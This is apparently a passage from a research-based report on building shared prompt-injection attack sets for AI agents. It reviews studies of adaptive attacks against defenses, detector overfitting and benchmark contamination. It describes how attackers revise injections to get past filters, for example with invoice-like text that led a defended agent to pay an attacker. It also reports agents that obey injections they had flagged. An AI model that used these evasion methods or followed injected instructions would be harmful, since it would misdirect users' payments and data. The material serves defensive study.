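On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Directive 26-04, which it describes as "harmonizing and improving" the 2021 directive and an older one (CISA, 2026). Agencies must repair high-risk flaws quickly and may put off lower-risk ones. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, reported that real-world risk now counts for more than a flaw's standard severity score. CyberScoop attributes this partly to AI changing how quickly attackers can exploit newly discovered flaws. The directive doesn't bind federal contractors directly, but *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that agencies must review their contracts with companies that run government systems.

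Deadlines can now be very short. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the order on Tuesday 27 October. PHP is a programming language behind many websites.

Due dates would also suit a growing attack set, since adding an attack could otherwise make a conforming agent fail overnight. If each new attack had a due date, the agent would keep its status until then, and its developer would know how long they had to respond. The deadline could be days for a dangerous attack on payments and months for a minor nuisance.

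### Shared prompts and rapid response

AI security researchers have begun to copy these arrangements. Malware analysts exchange detection rules as well as samples. The rules are often written in a language called YARA, and each one lists pieces of text or code and specifies which combinations count as a match. In 2025 the security researcher Thomas Roccia released NOVA, an open-source equivalent for prompts. A NOVA rule can check for keywords, compare a prompt's meaning with that of an example, or use a language model to judge the prompt. Roccia also runs PromptIntel, a shared database of malicious prompts.

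The three methods fail in different ways. Rewording an attack gets it past a keyword rule about as easily as changing a byte gets malware past a hash check. Comparing meanings catches many reworded attacks, but it may also flag an article that explains prompt injection, because the article can closely resemble an attack. A language model can consider context, but its answers may vary, and the text it checks may be written to mislead it.

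In *Rapid Response* (November 2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested a faster way to turn a few samples into a broad defense, working with jailbreaks rather than injections. They had a language model write many similar prompts from as little as one example of a jailbreak strategy, then used these prompts to train a classifier that screened what users typed. The best version cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further jailbreaks of the same kinds, and more than 15 on a harder set of variants.

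This was an early sign that one shared sample could protect against many attacks besides itself, which an exact signature can't do. The harder set still consisted of variations on strategies the system had seen, so the smaller factor measures resistance to modified attacks rather than to new strategies. The models and attacks are also now two years old.

Anthropic planned a similar method when it introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It would respond to newly discovered jailbreaks by generating synthetic ones that resembled them and training a new classifier on the results. This suggests that whoever maintains the required set of attacks should publish each new one with a description of how it works, so that small developers can generate variants instead of blocking only the published wording.

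### What carries over to agents

The arrangements for gathering and checking malware samples would work fairly well for attacks on AI agents. Two independent reporters could confirm that an injection is in use, and a custodian with no product to certify could accept reports from website owners and users as well as agent makers. Marx and Dessmann wanted independent ownership of the WildList because antivirus companies were supplying the samples, helping to fund the list and paying for tests based on it. Automatic reports from agents would reduce the dependence on volunteers but raise a privacy problem. Bontchev recognized this problem with macro viruses, whose samples were often confidential company documents. A record of an attack on an email agent may likewise contain the victim's mail, so someone would have to remove the private parts without breaking the attack.

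Malware samples and prompt injections themselves differ more. A malicious file usually does the same harm on any computer that can run it, which a laboratory can identify. An injection may succeed in a third of attempts against one agent and never against another, so validating it means recording which agents it misled and how often. An injection that misled only a retired model may not belong in a compulsory set.

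CISA's due dates work because an agency knows it has finished once it has installed the right update. Retraining a model only makes failure less likely, so a deadline for repairing agents would also have to state how low the failure rate must be.

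## Does resisting known attacks predict resisting new ones?

The attacks in a stored set are static, meaning they don't change in response to the defense. Since late 2025, several research teams have run both stored and newly written attacks against the same defenses to measure how much protection remains when an attacker changes the wording.

### How an adaptive attack works

An adaptive attacker repeatedly writes a text, tests it on the defended agent, scores the result, and revises the most promising version. On the invented library page, the first attempt might be a blunt request to renew the user's loans. If the agent ignores it, the attacker might present the renewal as part of the library's normal procedure. If the agent then looks up the loans without renewing them, the attacker keeps revising that version. A person can do this by hand, or a program can do it using a language model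 to write the revisions.

Security researchers judge a defense by the strongest attacker it might face, and they assume this attacker knows how the defense works. Averaging over many attackers would be misleading, because the weaker ones can copy whatever the strongest one finds and, on the web, paste it into a thousand pages.

### Twelve published defenses

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's own attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

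| Type of defense | Defenses | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Protective wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% against each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% against Data Sentinel, 95% against MELON |

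Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model keeps following it. Data Sentinel, a secret check, asks a model to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign that the text has taken control. MELON, another secret check, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarize what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the user's request can't have been the reason for them, so MELON flags a possible injection.

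The team used four kinds of attack: gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, search, and human attackers. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change, and the team found them unreliable on language models. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. Search attacks keep a pool of candidate texts and have a language model rewrite the best ones.

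More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Contestants wrote text to insert into a tool's output, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They didn't know whether a defense was active. Most submissions failed, including more than 99% of those against GPT-5 Mini behind Spotlighting, but every challenge was beaten at least once. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, contestants collectively succeeded in all 29 and the program in 69%. The best single contestant succeeded in 75%.

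Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defenses, because they followed each defense's original test procedure and chose the attack most likely to beat that defense. Readers therefore can't conclude from the table that PIGuard is better than StruQ. The table still shows that a published attack success rate near zero was poor evidence of safety for all four types of defense.

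The detailed results for Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching show a less consistent gap between static and adaptive attacks than the most quoted contrast, in which attack success seemed to rise from about 1% to over 95%. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on a model already trained to resist injections, which had a rate of only 5% without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the defense barely helped even against a known attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against sandwiching, well below 95%.

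Part of the gap also comes from how success was measured. A static attack gets one fixed text per scenario, while the search attack counted as a success if any of up to 800 queries worked.

The team excluded defenses that make the agent settle its plan before reading any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, no wording could have changed such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail. These defenses suit fewer tasks because an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do.

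### An attacker with six revisions

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) included defenses that limit an agent's actions, and gave the attacker far fewer resources. AutoDojo is a program that writes new injections for the AgentDojo benchmark and a newer one, AgentDyn. It starts from existing attacks and ranks them by how often they succeed. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then suggests why the better ones worked and writes a new version. The program tests that version and adds it to the ranking. It runs this cycle six times.

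The attacking program's only feedback is how many times each text succeeded. It has no access to the agent's reasoning and no information about which defense is running. Each text also has to work on several user requests, since someone who plants a hotel review can't choose what the next reader's agent will be doing.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on five models, using 389 combinations of user task and attack goal from AgentDojo. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older and easily misled model.

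| Defense | Tasks completed without an attack | Static attack success | AutoDojo success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in data | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
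| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard and CaMeL would both have scored perfectly on the stored attack. Against new wording, PIGuard failed more than a quarter of the time and CaMeL never failed. The results differ because the two defenses check different things. PIGuard scores every sentence that a tool returns and deletes those that look like injected instructions. CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone, while a second model that can't call tools reads the untrusted text. CaMeL also checks where the details of each tool call came from, so rewording an injection does little to help the attacker.

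In one banking example, new wording got past PIGuard. The user asked the agent to pay a bill whose text the attacker controlled. The static attack included a message addressed to the AI assistant, and PIGuard removed almost all of that message. AutoDojo wrote text that looked like an ordinary invoice and listed the attacker's account as the payee. This text contained no obvious command, so PIGuard passed it on and the agent paid.

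This trick works best when the user lets the document determine what the agent does. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything and 54.2% of cases where the user had said something like "do all the tasks on my list". The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only 24 cases, but most of the other filters showed the same pattern. If every user request in a shared attack set were as precise as asking for Saturday's opening hours, the set would make filters look stronger than they are.

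Defenses often reduced the number of ordinary tasks an agent completed. PIGuard cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 66.7% to 43.9%, and CaMeL cut it to 26.3%. On AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended, GPT-4o-mini completed 1.7% of tasks with ProtectAI, compared with 46.7% without a defense. ROPE had the best balance of protection and task completion on both benchmarks. It blocks a sensitive tool call if a value in it came from untrusted content rather than the user. However, several of the same researchers built ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

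The static attack sometimes did better than AutoDojo, mostly where the defense was weak. On Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defense, the static attack succeeded 50.4% of the time and AutoDojo 34.7%. Blunt commands work well on an undefended agent, and AutoDojo's subtler rewrites lost some of their force. Ma and colleagues also required AutoDojo to report a newly written text, even when one of its starting attacks had scored higher. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the true risk is at least the higher of the two figures.

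The results come from a single run, and only large differences are treated as findings. Newer models resisted attacks much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 without a defense failed on 0.3% of static attacks and 1.8% of AutoDojo's. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more capable model, still showed the main effect: with PIGuard, its failure rate was zero on the static attack and 8.2% on AutoDojo's.

### Checking actions against the user's request

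*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven existing defenses against six adaptive attacks on two small models. It compared the most successful static attack on each defense with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had looked strongest against static attacks, which succeeded less than 4% of the time on average on Qwen, but the best adaptive attack against each succeeded 50%, 30% and 25% of the time, respectively.

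These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the effect of adaptation, because the cases changed as well as the attacks. The static tests used 420 cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so the team ran them on only 40 cases, and chose ones in which a simple attack had already worked on the undefended model.

The team concluded that the defenses failed because most of them check whether a text resembles an injection, and the attacker controls the text. The attacker doesn't control the user's request, so for their own defense, RETA, the team trained a model to check before each tool call whether the action follows from that request. On the library page, the model would check whether the user had requested a renewal.

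He and colleagues also tested how well training on known attacks carries over to others. Without this training, Qwen failed on 33.3% of static attacks and 57.5% of attacks from a search program. Training on six other kinds of stored attack reduced those rates only to 26.0% and 50.0%. Training on attacks that a program had generated for variety reduced them to 4.2% and 17.5%, and the full RETA method reduced them to 2.9% and 7.5%. Training on known attacks therefore improved resistance to new ones, but only weakly until it covered many different strategies.

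RETA's failure rate across all six adaptive attacks averaged 2.9% on Qwen and 3.8% on Llama. Its ordinary performance stayed close to that of the undefended models, but under attack it completed fewer of the user's tasks on Qwen than MetaSecAlign did (55.8% against 69.2%). In some of its failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy but then carried it out.

It is too early to trust RETA. Its worst result on Qwen, a 7.5% failure rate, comes from three failures in 40 cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 20%. Its inventors also ran the attacks themselves. Ma and colleagues note that in image recognition, a 2020 study broke thirteen defenses whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

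### Recent commercial models

AI companies have begun to publish results of adaptive attacks on their own products, and the success rates look far lower than 90%. One of Anthropic's system cards has a section on adaptive attackers, separate from the one on outside testers, and includes a live program that rewards people for finding successful attacks. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.

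That 0.41% is a share of attempts, and it matches the rate for Mythos 5, the same underlying model, with a detector. The attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario and succeeded at least once in 27.5% of scenarios, which is the better figure to compare with the search results of Nasr and colleagues. It is still much lower than the 75% they found for GPT-5 Mini without a defense, though the scenarios and attackers were different. VentureBeat reported that in a graphical interface, which is a harder setting, safeguards lowered the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 only to 57.1%.

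OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, trained through self-play. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. OpenAI calls an attack "direct" when a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, which is closer to a jailbreak than to a hostile web page. When the attack was in material that an agent processes, Sol's average failure rate was 3.77%, and two other GPT-5.6 models had rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. Sol resisted direct attacks much better than attacks in processed material, so a shared set would need attacks for every route it claims to cover.

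*Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an outside study, found the same gap between static attacks and attacks that revise themselves in two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. It tested them on 7,826 harmful requests, with three judge models voting on every apparent success. Both models almost completely resisted static attacks that only disguised the wording of a request, so both would have scored almost perfectly on a test made only of such attacks. Self-revising attacks accounted for most of the successes, and the strongest one got Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5% of the requests.

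### Are such attackers realistic?

A partly valid objection to *The Attacker Moves Second* is that no real attacker has unlimited time, computing power and inside knowledge. The paper tested whether each defense could be broken and did not try to measure the resources needed. Its search program received the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger posting a product review would never see. Giving the program a description of the defense also helped, raising its success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%.

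But the attacks needed little effort. The search program's successful attacks typically took 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. AutoDojo had no inside information and only six revisions. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, its success rate was 26.0% after two revisions, 28.0% after six, and 30.8% after twelve. Giving it the detector's scores and the reason for each failure lowered its success rate to 23.4%, because it began writing texts that got past the detector but no longer influenced the agent.

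Anyone can also practice an attack in private by building a copy of a shop page, pointing a commercially available agent at it and revising the planted text until the attack works. The first attempt that defenders see may then be one that succeeds. A company that runs the model on its own servers could notice a customer testing hundreds of similar injections and close the account. This would hinder attackers, but less so if they need only a few dozen attempts.

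Limited attackers achieve less, and a defense that slows them has some value. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo beat PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard raised the typical number of queries needed for a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46. They accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Many attackers may only ever copy text they found online, and a fixed set of known attacks measures resistance to those attackers fairly well.

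But the two groups of attackers overlap, because once somebody finds a working text, others can use it without any skill. Ma and colleagues have released a library of the injections AutoDojo produced, so attacks that were adaptive when the program generated them are now static, and anybody can download them.

### Whether static tests at least rank products correctly

A static test that understates every product's failure rate could still help buyers if the product with the better score were usually safer.

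For models without added defenses, the evidence is encouraging. AutoDojo's five models rank in the same order under static and adaptive attacks, from GPT-4o-mini as the weakest to Claude Haiku 4.5 as the strongest. The four models in *The Attacker Moves Second* also roughly keep their order, but the differences between them almost disappear under adaptive attack. Static attacks succeeded 5% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 35% of the time against Llama 3.3, the model it was built from. The search attack succeeded 96% and 100% of the time, respectively. A buyer who relied on the static scores would have picked the better model but greatly overestimated its advantage.

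Defenses are harder to rank. In AutoDojo's results for GPT-4o-mini, the rank correlation between static and adaptive rates is about 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. PIGuard is the main exception, falling from joint first to sixth of ten defenses. Some of the agreement results from AutoDojo's method, which starts from stored attacks and revises them.

The results of He and colleagues for Qwen3-4B point the other way. These are averages over five static and six adaptive attacks.

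| Defense | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |

The rank correlation between static and adaptive averages here is only about 0.1, and slightly below zero on Llama. PIGuard has the best static average and the worst adaptive average on both models. Prompt sandwiching, which looks mediocre on static attacks, has the second-best adaptive average on both. With so few defenses and only 40 adaptive cases, one unusual defense can change the correlation a lot. Without PIGuard, the correlation would be about 0.8 on Qwen and 0.5 on Llama.

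Adaptive tests also produce conflicting rankings. PIGuard did worst in the tests by He and colleagues, but in *The Attacker Moves Second* it had the lowest attack success rate under the search attack on three of the four models. The two sets of tests used different attackers, cases and models. No static test could match both rankings, so a poor match is partly due to the adaptive tests. Rankings of whole models can also vary between tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark from Gray Swan, while in coding and computer-use tests it scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

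The static tests were already saturated for some models, as the WildList was. GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack in *The Attacker Moves Second*, both without added defenses and with each of the seven tested. Under the search attack, it failed 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defense. In AutoDojo's tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack also never succeeded against at least six of the ten defenses.

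A bad static score is more informative than a good one. In AutoDojo's results for GPT-4o-mini, every defense with a static rate above 10% had an adaptive rate above 30%. Among those below 10%, the adaptive rate ranged from zero to 28%. A pass/fail test could therefore reject the first group with some confidence, but if certificates also listed each passing product's score, buyers might see differences that the test can't measure.

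## Do defenses become fitted to a public attack set?

A public attack set can become a poor measure of security even if no attacker reads it, because developers will read it and need their products to pass. Some changes that help a product pass raise its score much more than its security. Statisticians call it overfitting when a system fits the examples in a test rather than the problem they represent.

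### Three routes to a better score

A developer can fit a defense to a public attack set by training on the attacks, training on close variants, or trying several defenses and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose the comment about renewing library loans is one of 200 public attacks, and an agent resists 70% of them and 70% of the new attacks it encounters on the web.

If the developer trains the agent on the 200 items until it resists them all, the agent may learn only their wording, in which case its resistance to fresh attacks stays at 70%. If the developer instead has a language model reword each item 50 times and trains the agent on the results, the agent may learn to resist 98% of attacks that use any trick in the set. If half of all fresh attacks use those tricks, the agent will then resist 84% of fresh attacks.

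A developer can fit an agent to a public attack set without training it, by choosing the version that scores best. Suppose the developer tries 20 versions of the agent's settings, all with a true score of 70%. On a set of 200 items, chance typically moves each score by about 3 percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 76% on average.

| What the developer does | Score on the public set | Resistance to fresh attacks |
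|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 70% |
| Trains on the items | 100% | 70% |
| Trains on close variants | 98% | 84% |
| Keeps the best of 20 versions | 76% | 70% |

A rule could forbid companies from training on the attacks in the set, though it would be hard to enforce. It could not sensibly forbid them from choosing between versions of an agent by score, because any company that tests every release and ships only the versions that pass is already doing so.

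### What happened to older AI tests

Researchers can look for overfitting to a test by building a new one the same way and comparing the scores. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two public collections of labeled images long used to compare image-recognition systems. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet test and by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 test.

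However, the systems' ranking hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old tests came with more than a point on the new ones. Overfitting should do the opposite, because gains that come from fitting a test shrink on fresh material. The researchers concluded that their new images were probably slightly harder. The results are reassuring about choosing systems by test score, which the field had been doing for years. They are weaker evidence about training on test items, because image researchers normally train on a separate set of pictures.

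Language models learn from web text, so test questions can easily get into their training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models on GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and GSM1k, a newly written equivalent. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k. Models that were more likely to reproduce the GSM8k problems tended to drop more, which suggests that they had seen those problems in training. The leading models showed little or no overfitting, and even the most overfitted model families could solve many of the new problems.

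SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, fared worse. It has 500 real faults from 12 open-source projects, and for a time most leading AI companies reported their scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a different test and called this one "increasingly contaminated", meaning that test questions or answers had entered models' training data. The projects and the repairs made by human programmers were public, and OpenAI found that the leading models could reproduce some of those repairs.

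The test also had faulty problems. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the test's 500 problems, had checks that rejected correct solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and nobody could be sure how much of the remaining gap was due to the models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

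Attacks posted on a public website can end up in training data without anyone cheating, because companies that collect web text for training may collect them too. The effect would probably be smaller than for SWE-bench, where the published repairs were the answers. Training on the text of an injection doesn't teach a model to ignore it unless the same page also shows what a well-behaved agent would do.

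### Detectors that meet unfamiliar attacks

Researchers usually test an injection detector by mixing several collections of attacks and harmless texts, training on most of the mixture and testing on the rest. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, instead held out one collection at a time for testing and trained on the others. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The 18 collections held about 105,000 texts, including jailbreaks and harmful requests as well as injections.

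On the usual test, the detector built on Llama 3.1 8B gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text 99.6% of the time. On collections left out of training, the figure was 91.2%. It therefore got about 1 pair in 250 wrong on familiar material and 1 in 11 on unfamiliar material. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. It also varied greatly between collections:

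| Collection | Accuracy when the detector trained on part of it | Accuracy when left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| enron (harmless emails only) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Because the Enron emails are all harmless, the third row means that false alarms rose from about 1% to 17%. A developer who looked only at the usual test would not expect this increase.

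One likely cause of the drop is that a detector can learn to recognize collections instead of attacks. Six of the collections contained only attacks and five contained only harmless texts, so knowing where a text came from was often enough to classify it. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a text's source collection, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the drop was still 12.5 points among collections that mixed attacks with harmless texts. Removing the features that looked most like shortcuts made almost no difference to the results, and Fomin does not claim that they caused the drop.

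Defenses also become fitted to an attack set when its texts repeat the same wording. The detector in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) scored 100% on a random tenth of its data and 75.5% on a test made up mostly of three attack types withheld from training. In the random test, 70.1% of the texts began with the same 50 characters as a text in the training data.

Such scores mislead buyers as well as developers. Liu describes a 2025 comparison of nine detectors. The comparison relied on BIPIA, a public set of injections in emails, tables and code, and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's test attacks when false alarms were held to 1%, the best result of 15 detectors. On AgentDojo, it caught only 2.1% and ranked thirteenth. Across all 15, a detector's rank on BIPIA had essentially no relationship to its rank on AgentDojo.

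PIGuard's published training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA. None contained the attacks reserved for testing, so its developers had followed standard practice. But the training attacks were close variants of the test attacks, because both came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. A buyer who then chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would be selecting it by a test that closely resembled its training data.

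### Commands, disguises and placements

WAInjectBench suggests that detectors learn to look for explicit instructions. Liu and colleagues, a separate team, collected 991 malicious texts from five attacks on web agents and had people mark which ones contained explicit instructions. One of the attacks, EIA, adds an element to a page so that the agent types the user's personal details into it. The best text detector caught all 62 EIA examples that included an explicit instruction, but all five detectors missed all 186 that didn't.

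Detectors did nearly as poorly on misleading image captions that contained no explicit instruction, and the best one caught 8%. They also missed attacks that did contain explicit commands. Malicious pop-ups surrounded their commands with other text, and no single text detector caught more than 1% of them. If a shared set consisted mostly of blunt commands, developers could fit their filters to commands and leave agents exposed to form fields that request too much information.

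Liu and colleagues also trained a simple detector on half of the malicious forum comments in a collection called WASP, then tested it on the other half and on different attacks. Before this training, it caught none of the WASP comments. Afterward it caught 90% of the WASP comments it hadn't seen, but still none of the other attacks.

The BrowseSafe results are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained a much larger model to detect injections in realistic web pages, then repeated the training, holding back different features for the test. These are the detector's F1 scores, out of 1.

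| What was new in the test | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.905 |
| Websites | 0.935 |
| Attack types | 0.863 |
| Placements on the page | 0.788 |

The detector probably scored higher on new websites because those pages were easier. It lost only about four points on new attack types, so some of what it had learned carried over to them. New placements were harder, for example when the detector was trained on attacks in some parts of a page and tested on attacks in others. Moving the library attack from a visitor comment to a table of branch addresses might therefore be a harder test for a detector than changing the pretext within the same comment.

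Zhang and colleagues also found that detectors trained without harmless text resembling attacks memorized the vocabulary of attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed another shortcut in the successor benchmark, BrowseSafe++, by pairing each attacked page with an otherwise identical copy without the injection, so detectors can't use topic or layout to tell them apart.

Chen and colleagues trained a small detector on 29,500 of these pairs. On BrowseSafe++ pages in HTML, it reached an F1 of 98.3 out of 100, compared with 91.6 for GPT-6 Astra, which they only prompted. The training and test pages came from the same production process, so familiarity with that process may explain part of the detector's lead. The team also found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it had flagged the same injection as an attack when asked directly. So a model could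 recognize every attack in a public set and still obey some of them.

### Thousands of attacks, few tricks

In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack. The experiment comes from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared two programs that write injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer.

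Each program attacked a small model on 560 practice tasks, and the team kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The team then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 other tasks, using three attack methods that neither had been trained on. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, which trains the model to reproduce its own behavior on clean pages. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attack methods.

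| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |
| Qwen, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |

Only the first row shows a large difference. The other rows differ by only one or two tasks (six versus five in the last row), which chance could easily explain. The team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

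The headline also needs some care, because he and colleagues compared two retrained models with each other, not one model before and after it received more attacks. The models' attack collections came from different programs and also differed in size, though only slightly for Llama (1,783 and 1,671 attacks). The experiment shows that a bigger collection from a more successful program need not produce a safer agent, but it gives no reason to think that adding attacks to a collection does harm.

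He and colleagues think the main reason is repetition. A program rewarded for every success can keep using one trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, so it is under little pressure to find another. Both programs had features meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its feature by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

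To test this explanation, the team had a language model describe the trick behind each successful attack and grouped the descriptions into a list. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list accounted for attacks from a separate source. As RL-Hammer's collection grew, its score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first two of nine stages. This explains why thousands of extra attacks might add little. It explains less clearly why the larger collection did worse, since both programs' scores stopped rising. The measure also depends on a language model's judgment and on a single outside source of attacks.

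### What to count

The number of attacks in a set is a poor guide to how much the set covers. In a set of 1,000 attacks, 900 might reword one trick while the other 100 each use a different one. An agent that resists only the common trick would score 90%, but it would score about 1% if the tester grouped the attacks by trick and weighted each group equally.

Attacks in a set can repeat the same goal as well as the same wording. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a published jailbreak collection whose prompts all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text added at the end. The paper introduces a replacement with 850 different requests. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) points out that a test may include many instructions that aim at only a few outcomes. Such a test may miss an attack that changes one important fact, such as the library's closing time, and leaves most of the answer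 correct.

A custodian could publish the number of distinct tricks, attacker goals and page placements alongside the number of items. A company that submitted 500 rewordings of one trick would then add only one to the count of tricks, so it could not make the set look broader than it is.

### When training teaches a general skill

Training on known attacks is also how a model learns to resist attacks, and that resistance may well carry over to new ones. In the RETA experiments, training on varied attacks made a model much more resistant to new ones. He and colleagues later rewarded their own attack program, PIPETTE, for finding new tricks and trained agents on what it found. Attacks that kept changing over about 250 attempts then succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Qwen completed 64.95% of harmless tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% before training. The team also changed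 the training method, so these results can't be attributed to variety alone.

Some detectors lose little accuracy on new kinds of attack. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and its detector still caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false alarms. But all four families are meant to make a model reveal its system prompt, so the detector could learn to recognize that one goal. Injections against a shopping agent may have various goals, such as a payment, an address or a biased recommendation.

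Horizon-Labs, the best detector in Liu's tests on both AgentDojo and the customer-service benchmark, was trained on structured tool outputs with planted instructions. Liu searched five of its training sources for copies of the test attacks and found none. This suggests that training on attacks in realistic surroundings can help a detector more than training on the exact attacks it will face. PIGuard, by contrast, had trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in customer-service records, but as short prompts rather than as part of a record. It caught 52.1% of the records containing attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those containing attacks it hadn't.

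### Telling learning from memorizing

Liu's comparison of seen and unseen attacks is a good model for testing a product trained on a public set. A tester could also change one thing at a time, much as Sayre did with the SunSpider code. The expected results depend on what the product has learned.

| Test material | Product memorized the items | Product learned the set's tricks | Product learned a general skill |
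|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| The same tricks, reworded and moved to new pages | Little gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Tricks and goals absent from the set | Little gain | Little gain | Large gain |

The tester also needs harmless versions of the same pages. In the experiment by He and colleagues, imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of harmless tasks that Llama completed from 40.2% to 15.5%, so part of the model's resistance may have come from doing less.

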